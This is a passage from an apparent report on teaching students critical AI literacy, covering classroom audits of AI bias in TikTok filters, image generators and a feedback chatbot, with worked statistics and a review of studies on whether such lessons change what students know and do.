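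The teachers also found it easier to talk about bias with their students. Alyssa credited experts who had explained step by step how software screens job applications. This supports the case for technical knowledge, since learning how a system works gave her the confidence to discuss whether it was fair.

The conditions were unusually favourable, because the researchers had known the teachers for 6 to 11 years and all five had already taught computing courses designed around equity. The study had no comparison group, and the teachers described their own progress to the people who had run the project. Noh and colleagues say they can't tell which part of the support made the difference, and they did not study what the students learned.

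The support would also be hard to provide to many teachers. If the National Academy for AI Instruction gave two paid weeks to each of the 400,000 teachers it hopes to train, it would have to fund 800,000 weeks of pay, plus the experts' time. A cheaper version might give teachers finished lessons and a few hours with someone who can explain how a system works, but nobody knows whether it would have the same effect.

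### What students chose to question

Teachers could let students choose some of the questions as well as reach their own answers. Ojeda-Ramirez and colleagues tried this at a Californian high school where 98% of students are Latinx. Three 11th-graders each worked with a teacher to plan a unit that would use generative AI and examine it. They met after school for five weekly 90-minute sessions, each of which opened with a discussion of a dilemma, such as bias in college admissions, the environmental cost of data centres or who counts as the author of AI-generated art.

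Klaus was planning a science fiction unit with his social studies teacher and wanted to begin it with "baby fishbowls", in which a few students debate a dilemma while the others watch. He gave AI's water use as an example, and thought that students who knew nothing about AI probably didn't know how much water it used either. His format is also a practical answer to the worry about politics, because students hear each other disagree before anyone tells them what to think.

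Violeta worked with her design teacher on a unit about restaurants. When the teacher asked how a restaurant might use a chatbot, she suggested customer service, dietary requests and loyalty programmes. But she thought AI couldn't replace much else, "because it's all about the people that make it". The teacher used her ideas in the unit and later proposed that students redesign their restaurants for 2035, keeping in mind that many people in the area struggled to get enough food.

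Ojeda-Ramirez and colleagues argue that the students' knowledge shaped the choice of what to question in the units. This is more convincing for Violeta than for Klaus. Her point about restaurants came from knowing the community, although her teacher had chosen the topic. The researchers had picked Klaus's dilemmas for the opening discussions, and he said those discussions had supplied the information for the unit. With three students at one school, the study can show that this kind of planning is possible but not what teenagers in general would choose.

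In these conversations, the students talked about water and restaurant work more than about software that grades or monitors them. They may care more about those things, or they may not know what software their school uses. A teacher who wants a class to question the school's own systems will probably have to introduce one, for example by starting the first lesson with a detector's report on a student's essay.

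## How students audit an AI system in class

A detector's report on one essay can start a good discussion, but it can't show whether the detector treats some groups of students worse than others, because one wrong flag may be due to chance. Students can look for a pattern by doing an algorithm audit, in which they vary what they put into a system and compare what comes out. They don't need the company's code or training data.

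*Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps*, by Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, divides an audit into forming a hypothesis, generating systematic inputs, running the test, analysing the outputs and reporting the results. The steps come from professional audits, including one of Google's image search. Its researchers suspected that pictures of people at work would show gender and racial bias. They searched for 100 occupations, collected the top 100 images for each, and paid people to label the race and gender of the workers in them. Compared with American employment figures, the search results overrepresented men and, even more strongly, White people. A class can follow the same steps on a smaller scale.

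### Two teenagers and a TikTok filter

Morales-Navarro and colleagues tried the steps with 14 teenagers, aged 14 and 15, in a summer workshop at an American science centre. The teenagers designed TikTok filters, which use generative AI to alter pictures of people, and then audited each other's. The filter from one pair, whom the researchers call Ishmael and Ziyi, was supposed to give people red hair, red clothes and a cloudy sky behind them.

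Ziyi and Ishmael spent the first hour and a half playing with the filter and forming a hypothesis. Ziyi noticed that it turned everyone into a woman. When Ishmael tried it on himself, it showed him as a light-skinned woman with red nails. They decided to test whether the filter always made people look female and exaggerated their feminine features. This was a good hypothesis because a single man who still looked like a man afterwards would have counted against it.

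Generating inputs took two hours and was one of the hardest steps. The researchers asked for at least 30 pictures and supplied a chart with two axes, which the pair labelled gender and hair length. They began with male and female celebrities, and added non-binary people after a member of staff asked about them. They also varied skin colour, although their hypothesis didn't mention race. A chart like this helps students see which kinds of pictures are missing. If all the men had short hair and all the women had long hair, nobody could tell whether the filter was reacting to gender or hair length.

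The pair ended up with 33 pictures. They spent two hours running them through the filter, pasting each before-and-after pair into a table and noting any change in hairstyle, clothes, gender or skin tone. They then had an hour to analyse the results. Everyone in the altered pictures looked female and had blush and tanned skin. Only 75% had red hair, which the filter's designers wanted, while every picture showed a change they hadn't asked for.

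The pair also reported that their original pictures were 60% male, 30% female and 30% non-binary, which adds up to 120%. The error doesn't affect the main finding, but another pair checking the table would probably have caught it.

For the last step, the pair made a funny TikTok video to tell the filter's designers what they had found. The researchers chose this pair because its work was the most promising of the three groups they recorded, so other students may need more help. In an earlier workshop, the researchers had only asked teenagers to look for moments when filters went wrong, and the teenagers often collected evidence haphazardly.

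### Checking the students' counts

In the second week of the workshop described in *Learning AI Auditing*, by Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, all 14 teenagers pooled their work to audit the image model behind the filters. In the first week, each group had run only about 30 tests, too few for firm conclusions.

The hypothesis began with an experiment by a boy called Kayden. When he typed "basketball player", the model made people look Black, and when he typed "tennis player", it made a woman look White. An adult combined this with other students' ideas and hypothesized that the model reinforces gender and race stereotypes about occupations. The teenagers chose 25 occupations, including some that professional auditors rarely test, such as tattoo artist and nail technician. They wrote four prompts for each occupation and tried every prompt on 12 photos, six of women and six of men, for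 a total of 1,200 tests.

The researchers later labelled the same pictures themselves. These are some of the results.

| Altered pictures | Teenagers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Rappers who looked masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Carpenters who looked masculine | 92% | 94% |
| Fast food workers who looked feminine | 80% | 75% |
| Priests who looked masculine | 100% | 83% |

The counts mostly agree, although they differ a lot for priests. The researchers used the teenagers' own pictures, so the comparison tests how well the teenagers labelled the results, not how well they chose the inputs.

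Labelling was hard for the adults too. When three researchers first judged whether the model had changed people's complexion, they agreed only about half the time, so they replaced the question with a clearer one. Ziyi had seen the same problem with age and suggested counting pictures with wrinkles or grey hair instead of guessing who looked older. Other students can check that count, though it is only a proxy, since a person can look older without either.

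Five of the six groups reported on age, which wasn't part of the hypothesis, while only two reported on race. The researchers found that signs of age changed in nearly half of the pictures. Apparent race changed in 13% of the pictures overall, but in 60% of the pictures of rappers.

### The Pennsylvania lessons

A team at the University of Pennsylvania turned this work into four free high school lessons that require no coding, with help from teachers like those in Noh and colleagues' study (Penn GSE, 2025). The US National Science Foundation cancelled its funding early, and several private foundations then supported the project.

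The first lesson introduces algorithmic bias. CRAFT's *How do algorithms reflect bias in everyday search results?*, part of a Stanford collection of AI lessons, is a 60-minute version. Students search for pictures of common occupations, look for patterns of race and gender, and discuss how it feels to be misrepresented or left out and what ordinary people can do about it.

The second lesson, "Audits & Inquiry", covers auditing as a form of investigation. In the third, students carry out a full audit of TikTok's AI Manga filter, which redraws people as cartoon characters. According to CRAFT's *How can I audit the algorithms behind everyday social media filters?*, this lesson takes 120 minutes, and students work from a ready-made database of pictures and results, so a school that blocks TikTok can still teach it. However, students skip some of the hardest work because they choose among inputs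 that somebody else has collected. For example, they can find out what the filter does to a person in a wheelchair only if the database includes a picture of one.

In the fourth lesson, students use micro:bit CreateAI, a tool for training a small model and running it on a pocket-sized computer. CSTA, the American association of computer science teachers, notes that a beginners' unit for this tool lets students discover why training data need to be diverse. If one student trains a model to recognise a wave using only her own right arm, it may fail when a left-handed classmate tries it. She can then add his movements to the training data and test the model again. Students can't do this with TikTok, because they can't see or change its data. *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar, earlier workshop in which teenagers built machine-learning projects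 and then audited each other's.

*K-12 AI Auditing Lessons* (Butapetch, Fields and colleagues, 2025) estimates that all four parts take about two weeks of class time. Teachers with less time can do the first two and then either of the others. The TikTok audit probably suits teachers who want students to question a company's product, while the micro:bit is better for showing students where bias comes from.

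Yasmin Kafai, who helped create the lessons, suggests an easier version for middle schools. She told Penn GSE that teachers can plant a bias in a small dataset for students to find, so that the teacher knows the right answer. One possible variation is to give half the class a dataset with no bias, since students who always find bias may learn to expect it.

### A worked audit of a feedback tool

The five steps also work on software that schools use to judge students, though none of these lessons covers it. Suppose a class wants to know whether its school's chatbot-based feedback tool treats English learners differently. The hypothesis is that the tool will focus more on grammar if the prompt says the writer is an English learner.

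The teacher writes a short essay with a few spelling mistakes and a weak second paragraph. The class prepares two prompts asking a chatbot for feedback on it, identical except that one includes the sentence "The student is an English learner." Students run each prompt 30 times because a chatbot can give different replies to the same prompt.

Every test needs a fresh chat with any memory feature turned off, or earlier messages could affect the reply. The students alternate between the two prompts so that any update to the tool halfway through affects both sets of replies about equally.

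Before reading any replies, the class agrees to count a reply as mostly about grammar if more than half of its comments are about spelling, grammar or punctuation. The teacher then removes any mention of English learners from the replies and shuffles them, so the students who count the comments don't know which prompt produced which reply and their expectations can't affect the result.

| Prompt | Grammar dominates | Grammar does not dominate | Total |
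|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "English learner" | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Unlabelled | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Grammar dominates 70% of the labelled replies and 40% of the unlabelled ones, a difference of 30 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain this, the class starts by assuming that the label makes no difference. In that case, the best estimate of how often grammar dominates is the share across all 60 replies, which is 33/60, or 0.55. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two sets of 30 would typically vary by chance, is:

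√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/30 + 1/30)) ≈ 0.128

Dividing the difference by the standard error gives z = 0.30/0.128, or about 2.3, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the label had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time.

Students who haven't learned about standard errors can do a similar test with cards. They write "grammar" on 33 of 60 cards, shuffle them, deal two piles of 30 and count the "grammar" cards in each pile. The piles will differ by nine or more in about 4% of deals. The formula gives 2% because it is an approximation, but both figures are below the usual 5% limit.

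The class can be fairly confident that the label matters, but not about how much, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 54 points. If the class had run each prompt only ten times and got the same percentages (seven replies for one prompt and four for the other), z would be just 1.3, and chance could easily explain the difference. Even with 30 chats for each prompt, a class would miss a true difference of 30 points about a third of the time, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a tool is fair.

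Students can also fool themselves by measuring too many things. If they compare the replies on ten unrelated features, such as length or amount of praise, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the label affects none of those features. They should choose their main measure before they start.

### What the class can't conclude

The audit shows that adding the sentence changed the replies, but not why. The model may have learned from human writing that teachers correct English learners' grammar, or it may have treated the sentence as a request for help with English. It might also react to any personal detail. To test this last possibility, the class could run 30 more chats and write in the prompt that the student plays the trumpet.

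The class also tested only one essay. From the sixty replies, students can learn a lot about how the tool responds to that essay, but very little about how the tool would respond to a lab report or an essay with no spelling mistakes. A better second audit would test 30 different essays, each with and without the label. Tan and colleagues found a similar effect across 600 essays, which makes the invented result more believable but doesn't show that this school's tool behaves the same way.

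The audit also does not show what happens in real classrooms. Teachers may never tell the tool who is an English learner, or they may rewrite its comments before students see them. Some English learners may want more help with grammar. To find out whether anyone is worse off, the class would have to ask how teachers use the tool and compare what students learn from the two kinds of feedback.

Kafai told Penn GSE that students can use simple statistics to make a judgement call about whether a system is biased. The statistics show only a difference. To call it bias, students also have to argue that the purpose of the feedback doesn't justify it. For example, if they found that the labelled replies gave less feedback on the weak second paragraph, they could point that out. An honest report would give the date, the essay, both prompts and the counting rule, and limit its claim to what the class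 tested.

### What teenagers find without help

Many students will notice problems without learning the five steps. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran two-hour workshops with 17 teenagers, mostly girls with some computing experience. They asked the teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions by getting results that were wrong or harmful, or that the teenagers disagreed with.

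The teenagers drew on what they knew. One who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated picture weren't recognisable, and one who knew a lot about sharks spotted the wrong species. Others tried recent slang or the coming presidential election. In their written logs, they recorded 32 successful attempts to break a system, and the researchers agreed that all of them had succeeded. But the teenagers mostly looked for technical failures, false information and political controversy. Only 11.4% of their prompts were about identity, such as race, gender or who does a particular job.

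Solyst and colleagues then taught a 15-minute lesson on bias. They showed examples such as an image search for "secretary" that returned mostly White women, and asked how biased AI can hurt people. The teenagers then tried to break the same systems again.

| Type of prompt | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 11.4% | 48.4% |
| Controversial topics | 28.9% | 14.1% |
| Creative scenarios | 20.2% | 14.1% |
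| Fact checks | 16.7% | 4.7% |

What the teenagers looked for clearly changed after the lesson. But they had just seen several examples of identity bias, so some may have been copying those rather than applying a new idea. There was also no control group, and the second attempt was only about half as long as the first. The teenagers checked fewer facts and found less misinformation after the lesson, which may have been one of its effects. Solyst and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of help can narrow students' attention and lead them to miss problems that adults wouldn't think of.

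Finally, the teenagers used a tool that put the pictures from two prompts side by side. One compared "soccer player" with "ballet dancer" and got mostly men for the first and mostly women for the second. Either set alone could have seemed unremarkable. Two girls had not tested for social bias even after the lesson, but did so with this tool. One of them compared an African American and a White American "in the neighborhood", and worried that children would grow up thinking some groups have better houses.

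The tool also had a form for the teenagers to rate the harm, explain who could suffer it and suggest an improvement. The researchers agreed that there was harm in 19 of the 20 reports and found the reasoning compelling in 18. The form probably helped, since the earlier worksheets did not call for these explanations. But comparing a few pictures is only the start of an audit. To find out how often the difference appears, the teenagers would have had to repeat each prompt many times, as in the test of the feedback tool.

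One boy asked an image generator for portraits of a "genius person" and a "dumb person" and got mostly White men for both. A comparison by race or gender might have ended there, but he decided that the generator shouldn't draw a "dumb person" at all.

### Discussing whether a system should exist

Audits work well for checking whether a system treats people differently, but less well for deciding whether anyone should use it. A facial recognition system could pass an audit of its error rates and still let a school track students around the building.

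UC Davis School of Education's *New Study Calls for a More Critical Approach to AI Education* describes a high school English class that watched the documentary *Coded Bias* and then discussed facial recognition, surveillance and algorithmic bias in small groups. Some students recalled sharing fingerprints with friends to unlock each other's phones, which had seemed harmless. This led the group to ask why companies market fingerprints and face scans as a convenience when they also make surveillance easier.

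Jennifer Higgs and her colleagues found that students developed these ideas by questioning and extending each other's comments. They recommend analysing AI the way an English class analyses a text, and suggest a school's own technology policy as one text to study. The weakness of this approach is that a confident student can persuade the group of something false.

In Civics of Technology's *Conduct Technology Audits*, an "audit" means that students research a technology instead of testing it. They then discuss whether, or under what conditions, it is ethical to use. Finally, they decide what they will do themselves and whether their class, school or district should keep using it. A class could do this after auditing the feedback tool, when it would have some of its own evidence to discuss.

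### Starting from what students know

Younger children may first need to learn that AI can be wrong. In *Critical AI Literacy through Exploring Generative AI Limitations*, Solyst, Pan and colleagues worked with 11 Black girls aged 9 to 12 at a summer camp. All the girls had used ChatGPT, and most thought at first that nobody could break it. One suggested that nobody could because intelligent people had made it.

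The girls sent ChatGPT 145 prompts. It gave unsatisfactory replies to 11 of their 63 factual questions and to 12 of their 21 prompts about slang and pop culture. A girl who asks what "clock that tea" means can judge the answer better than many adults can, so the exercise lets her be the expert. A newer model might do better on the same phrases, but by then she will have newer slang to test it with.

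As far as the records show, the girls didn't identify the bias themselves, and the researchers noted it when they read the logs. For example, one girl asked for a picture of a boy with dreads and got one of a White boy. A teacher could stop at a picture like that and ask the class what they notice.

Older girls noticed more when the bias interfered with their work. In *Grillz on a hijabi* (Solyst, Fong and colleagues, 2025), five Black Muslim teenagers designed fashion collections with ChatGPT during a three-day workshop. It kept giving them thin, light-skinned fashion models. It drew hijabs with hair showing and dresses that were too revealing, and when one girl asked for no makeup, it made the model look masculine. The girls had to write longer and longer prompts to get clothes they would wear. One concluded that White girls probably make up most of the data.

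An auditor has to decide in advance what to measure, and few auditors would think to check whether a hijab covers the hair. These girls found the problem because they wanted a particular picture and knew what it should look like. They also learned how much extra work a biased tool can give its users, which an audit that counts only the final pictures would miss. But their explanation about the data was a guess, and the workshop didn't test it.

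Tiera Tanksley, an American education researcher, has worked with Black students on the AI in their own schools. Solyst and colleagues describe Tanksley's 2024 study as showing how these students use their knowledge of algorithms to challenge, rebuild and reimagine the systems around them. Students in the TikTok audits took the software's purpose as given and asked how well it served different people. A class that followed Tanksley's approach might list every system that watches or scores them during a school day, then design a replacement for the one they dislike most. Some students might propose replacing a hallway camera with another adult.

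### Games with image generators

Counting can miss bias in how a picture portrays someone. If a class asks for 20 carpenters and gets ten men and ten women, the gender count is balanced even if the men are sawing wood and the women are posing. Foka designed three games to teach students to notice this kind of bias and tried them with 15 fine-arts undergraduates in Greece (*Playing Bias*, 2026).

In the first game, students compare AI-generated pictures with a famous artwork. Each student has a role, such as describing only what is visible or looking for symbols. A team earns one point for a concrete observation and two for linking it to a meaning or turning it into a testable hypothesis. The scoring slows down students who would rather generate more pictures.

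In the second activity, students collect stereotypes of a role such as "housekeeper" from films, advertising and other sources. They then write a prompt that describes someone in that role with dignity, without naming the job. They change one part of the prompt at a time to see whether the stereotype comes back.

The third game is closest to an audit. Students write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as gender, and add the same unexpected element to both. Foka's students asked for pictures of male and female carpenters with a ballet theme. The men looked competent and well equipped, while the women posed decoratively with flowing hair. The pictures made some students reconsider their belief that gender stereotypes were fading.

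The ballet theme makes the result harder to interpret. Both prompts included it, but people associate ballet with women, so the model may have responded to the combination of ballet and gender. Running the prompts again without ballet would show how much it mattered, and Foka plans tests like this. Foka presents the results as illustrations because one person analysed the students' work. The students found it easier to see a bias than to explain it, and a short glossary linking theoretical terms to details such as camera angle helped them.

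### Privacy and terms of use

Students can easily test a system with their own faces and essays, but they may not be able to control what a company does with that material once they upload it. In the TikTok workshop, the researchers provided phones and private accounts so that nobody had to use their own. Solyst and colleagues told teenagers not to enter personal information in their tests of everyday systems. The teacher in the invented class avoided the problem by writing an essay for the audit.

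Companies' terms of use can also limit what a class does. Many set a minimum age, and some forbid automated queries or cap the number of pictures or messages on a free account. Where age limits or European privacy law prevent students from opening accounts, Foka suggests that the teacher run the prompts or bring in results made beforehand. If students split the work across several accounts, they should run both versions of the prompt equally often on each one, so that a difference between accounts isn't mistaken for an effect of the label.

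### Upsetting results

A successful search for bias can produce insulting pictures of the students in the room. In the workshop with 17 teenagers, the mood was playful while they tried to break the systems together, but when they worked more individually with the comparison tool, they most often reported surprise and disgust. Even the innocent prompt "why is my" made one girl uncomfortable, because Google suggested a phrase about a wife yelling.

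Foka recommends that teachers run any sensitive prompts about identity themselves. They can then check the results and leave some out, though students may learn less if they see only the mild ones. It also helps to let students work together and to let anyone skip a topic without explaining why, so that a Black student, for example, doesn't have to collect racist pictures for her classmates to learn about racism.

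### Systems that change

A company can update its model at any time, so a lesson that worked last year may not work with a new class. Kafai therefore suggests that teachers may want datasets they can use for several years. Saved results are reliable for teaching the method, but they don't show whether the current version still has the problem.

Students auditing a live system should record the date, the exact prompts and, if they can see it, the model's version, and save every reply. If next year's class uses the same essay and counting rule and finds a difference of 5 points instead of 30, it will have some evidence that the tool has changed. But with 30 chats for each prompt, chance could account for much of that drop, so the class should run more chats before saying the company has fixed the problem.

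## Whether the lessons change what students know and do

The teenagers who audited TikTok filters found real patterns in them, but adults supplied the phones, the charts and hours of help. A school also needs to know whether students will act differently months after such lessons, when a chatbot gives them a bad answer or an AI detector flags their essay. Researchers have mostly studied easier outcomes. They often ask students whether they understand AI better, sometimes test that understanding, and occasionally watch students use a chatbot. They have rarely studied whether students can argue against a biased system, which critical AI literacy is supposed to teach.

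### What students say about themselves

Day of AI Australia, which gives schools free lessons on AI, ran one-day workshops at three government schools in New South Wales. Students aged 12 to 17 learned how AI systems learn from data and discussed bias and misinformation, then covered either online safety or careers. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 205 surveys from before the workshops and 163 from after them.

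Students rated their understanding of bias and errors in AI higher after the workshop, with an effect size (r) of 0.302, calculated by dividing the test's z-score by the square root of the number of answers (5.725/√359). If we picked one student from before the workshop and one from after it, the later student would rate her own understanding higher about 67% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

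After an hour on bias, a student may agree that she understands it just because she now knows the word. The survey's list of products gives better evidence of learning. The share of students who knew that Netflix uses AI rose from 38.5% to 65.6%, and the share for Spotify rose from 60.5% to 76.7%. The figures for calculators and microwaves hardly changed, so students weren't just ticking more boxes. But a student can know that Netflix uses AI without knowing that her school does.

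The workshops had no comparison group, and the surveys were anonymous, so nobody could match a student's second answers to her first. Because 35 students never handed in the second survey, the average rating could have risen even if nobody learned anything. Suppose 160 of 200 students rate their understanding at 3 out of 5 and 40 bored students rate theirs at 1, for an average of 2.6. If the bored students skip the second survey and the others give the same rating as before, the average rises to 3.

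A randomised trial with good follow-up could avoid these problems. *Promoting Middle School Students’ Ethical Awareness of AI*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026, describes one with 1,500 students in urban China, the largest trial of these lessons. According to the abstract, early comments from the principal and students suggest a critical need for such workshops, but it doesn't report whether the workshop raised anyone's awareness.

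### What they understand

It is harder for students to do well on a knowledge test just by giving the answers they think are wanted. *Developing Middle School Students' AI Literacy* (Lee, Ali and colleagues, 2021) reported significant increases in students' knowledge of potential bias after an online workshop during the pandemic. But a rise in scores doesn't by itself show that a lesson worked, as a larger experiment with adults shows.

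In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 605 American adults to an interactive tutorial, the same material as a static PDF, or no tutorial. Each person had one of four topics, such as fairness or how a dataset reflects its makers' choices. In the interactive version, people could change a dataset and watch the results change. Before and after, participants answered multiple-choice questions about real cases, including an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked female applicants lower. They had to identify the main problem and how to reduce it.

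Here are the average scores on two of the topics.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets, interactive tutorial | 53% | 67% | 14 points |
| Datasets, no tutorial | 46% | 58% | 12 points |
| Diversity, interactive tutorial | 69% | 81% | 12 points |
| Diversity, no tutorial | 63% | 71% | 8 points |

Zhao and colleagues first compared each group's scores before and after. On diversity, the gain with the interactive tutorial was statistically significant, while the gain without any tutorial narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). This is weak evidence that the tutorial worked. The two gains differ by only 4 points, and judging from the published p-values, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so chance could easily produce it.

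They then compared the groups with each other, adjusting for where people started. With scores running from 0 to 1, they estimated:

later score = constant + 0.22 × earlier score − 0.01 (if static) − 0.04 (if no tutorial)

Among people with the same earlier score, those with no tutorial did 4 percentage points worse than those with the interactive one. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from about 10 points worse to 2 points better. Those with the static tutorial did 1 point worse than the interactive group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

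The analyses differ because the first tests whether a group improved, while the second tests whether it improved more than it would have without the tutorial. People who had no tutorial may have improved because the first questions showed them what to look for, or because the later questions were easier. Comparing the interactive group only with itself counts any such improvement as an effect of the tutorial.

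The tutorials may still have helped, since a benefit of several points would fit the data. The test was short, with only two questions on each topic beforehand. The figure of 0.22 means that a student who scored 10 points higher than another on the first test could expect to score only about 2 points higher on the second, which suggests that the scores depended a lot on luck.

On questions about topics they hadn't been assigned, people with no tutorial scored 14 points lower than the interactive group, after an adjustment for how well they did on their own topic. The static group scored 6 points lower than the interactive group, but this difference was not significant. Learning about one kind of AI problem may therefore help people recognise others, and a plain PDF, which a school could print, may do this nearly as well as a simulation.

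### What they do with a chatbot

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) watched 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 use a chatbot to solve six science problems at a French middle school. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem but, without telling the pupils, left important information out of half the prompts. Two days earlier, 76 of the pupils had attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, where they practised judging prompts and replies on other subjects.

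Pupils from the workshop used fewer of the poor prompts than the other pupils. When they did use one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers scored an average of 11.38 out of 20, compared with 10.29. The pupils could use the chatbot throughout, so the scores measure how well they worked with it, not how much science they learned.

In a questionnaire about AI before the exercises, the pupils reported, among other things, whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and thought its answers reliable. Their responses had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01), so the questionnaire would have been of little use to a teacher deciding who needed help. Part of the problem may be that it mixes knowledge with attitudes and that nobody has formally validated it for this age group.

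Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and didn't measure science ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The difference in final scores (p = 0.040) is also less certain than it looks, because the calculation ignores the grouping of pupils into classes. An especially good science teacher in one class could account for some of the gap.

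A shorter lesson in Estonia had a worse result. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 final-year students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limits and how to use it well. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text. Both groups then decided whether to accept ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, four of which it had answered wrongly.

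The table compares the two experiments. The suggestions are prompts in the French experiment and ChatGPT's answers in the Estonian one, so the percentages can be compared only within each country.

| | Accepted good suggestions | Accepted bad suggestions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
| France, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |
| Estonia, brief introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
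| Estonia, longer text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

The most important measure is the gap between how often students accept good suggestions and how often they accept bad ones, because a student who rejects everything also loses the good suggestions. In France, the gap was wider for pupils who had attended the workshop, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Estonia, the longer text mostly made students reject correct answers. Students who read it made the right decision on about 4.6 of the eight puzzles, compared with 5.0 for those who read only the introduction. Yet the students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

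The Estonian study is very small, and Puppart and Aru removed five students for rushing through the longer text, which could have made the groups less alike. Still, the result is consistent with the concern that lessons about AI's faults make students cynical. The French pupils had two hours and practised on real replies, which seems more likely to teach them when to be suspicious than four minutes of reading about ChatGPT's mistakes.

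In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that a game could make adults harder to persuade. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to watch a video on the history of AI or to play the game, in which they acted as a language model in training by choosing the next word in a sentence and picking the better of two replies. A chatbot then tried to persuade each person to donate to a children's charity, give money for no particular reason, or book a featured hotel.

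People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot than people who had watched the video. If half of the video group had gone along, about 37% of the players would have. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 65% lower. Players were also less likely to go along when the chatbot asked for the charity, so the game may have made people warier of AI in general. Whether that's an improvement depends on how good the chatbot's advice is.

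None of these exercises required anyone to notice that a system treated one group worse than another. A pupil can ask good follow-up questions about photosynthesis without considering whose essays the school's marking software was trained on.

### Whether they can argue against a system

*Developing Self-Advocacy Skills through Machine Learning Education* (Register and Spiro, 2022) builds on a 2020 experiment that is the closest early test of whether lessons help people contest algorithms. Participants learned about linear regression, a method that fits a line to past data and uses it to predict new cases. One group got only the facts, a second worked with an imaginary person's data, and a third used their own. They then wrote letters objecting to badly performing systems in hypothetical situations. People who had learned with their own data were better at basing their objections on how the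 model worked.

An invented example suggests why. Suppose a class fits this line to predict test marks:

predicted mark = 40 + 5 × hours of study

A model predicts that a student who studied French for two hours will score 50. She scores 85, because her family speaks French at home. She can see that the model used only her hours of study and a pattern from other students. If a college later used a similar model to keep her out of a course, she could name the missing information instead of just saying that the decision was unfair.

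Register and Spiro tried a similar approach with 77 Facebook users, who uploaded the list of interests that Facebook had recorded for them. A randomly chosen group took a tutorial on collaborative filtering, a common way to choose recommendations. The system finds the friend whose interests are most like yours, then recommends whatever that friend likes that isn't already on your list. The other group only looked at their own data.

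Before the study, 40% of each group mentioned friends when explaining how Facebook guesses people's interests. Afterwards, 83% of the tutorial group did, compared with 60% of the others. Register and Spiro then asked everyone to imagine that Facebook had recommended something harmful, and to describe what had gone wrong and what could be done about it. One participant pointed out that a queer user with conservative relatives might see advertisements for conversion therapy because of the relatives' interests. Participants suggested letting users choose which friends affect their recommendations, which could prevent this kind of harm.

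People who understood the algorithm mentioned friends in these arguments significantly more often. But Register and Spiro randomly assigned only the tutorial, and some of the people who understood the algorithm had learned about data science years earlier and may have been better at this sort of argument anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the tutorial improved anyone's argument. The participants were also unusually ready to object. Many came through the first author's social networks or Facebook groups, some of them for activists, and only one of the 77 trusted Facebook to act with its users' interests in mind.

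Nobody in either experiment received the arguments or had to decide whether to change anything because of them. The researchers looked for an explanation of the algorithm, which is sensible to want in an objection, but a school might care more about other evidence. For example, a student accused of cheating could clear herself by showing her drafts, without knowing how an AI detector works.

### Why critical AI literacy is hard to measure

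Many researchers still rely on students' ratings of themselves. Jones, of Oregon Health & Science University, reviewed 39 studies that measured AI literacy in higher education and found mostly self-reports and few objective tests. Another review, *On the Measurement of AI Literacy Among Students in Higher Education*, also criticises the field for relying too much on self-reports.

Students' self-ratings may partly measure confidence. Wan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy*, combined 36 studies with 25,251 university students and found a correlation of 0.495 between AI literacy and self-efficacy, the belief that one can succeed at something. The link was stronger when researchers had written or assembled their own self-report questionnaires than when they used objective measures. Confident students may know more,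 but they may also rate themselves higher on both questionnaires.

Objective tests are hard to design for questions about justice, which often have no agreed answer. A fair test would have to score students' reasons, and markers would need to give a good argument for keeping the New York placement algorithm the same credit as a good argument for dropping it.

Tests can also reward students for seeing bias everywhere. A student who always answers "biased" gets full marks if all ten systems in a test are biased, but only half marks if five of them are fair. Zhao and colleagues took their cases from the AI Incident Database, a collection of things that have gone wrong with AI, so their participants had to identify the problem but never had to decide whether there was one.

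The tests also come too soon after the lessons. Clerc and colleagues waited two days, and the researchers in Australia and Estonia measured their results on the day of the lesson, but a student is unlikely to need what she learned that soon. Some courses are longer. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) describes one that gave nearly 180 American students college credit for studying responsible AI with mentors and live discussions. Their teachers found it more engaging and rigorous than typical high school work. That is a good reason to try the course elsewhere, but students who work hard in a course may still not question a wrong decision a year later.

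Another difficulty is that some studies relied on volunteers. Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools, and ten took part. Zhao and colleagues and Fan and colleagues recruited adults through a website that pays people to join studies. Lessons that work for people who choose to take part may work less well for bored 14-year-olds who have to attend.

### A trial that would settle more

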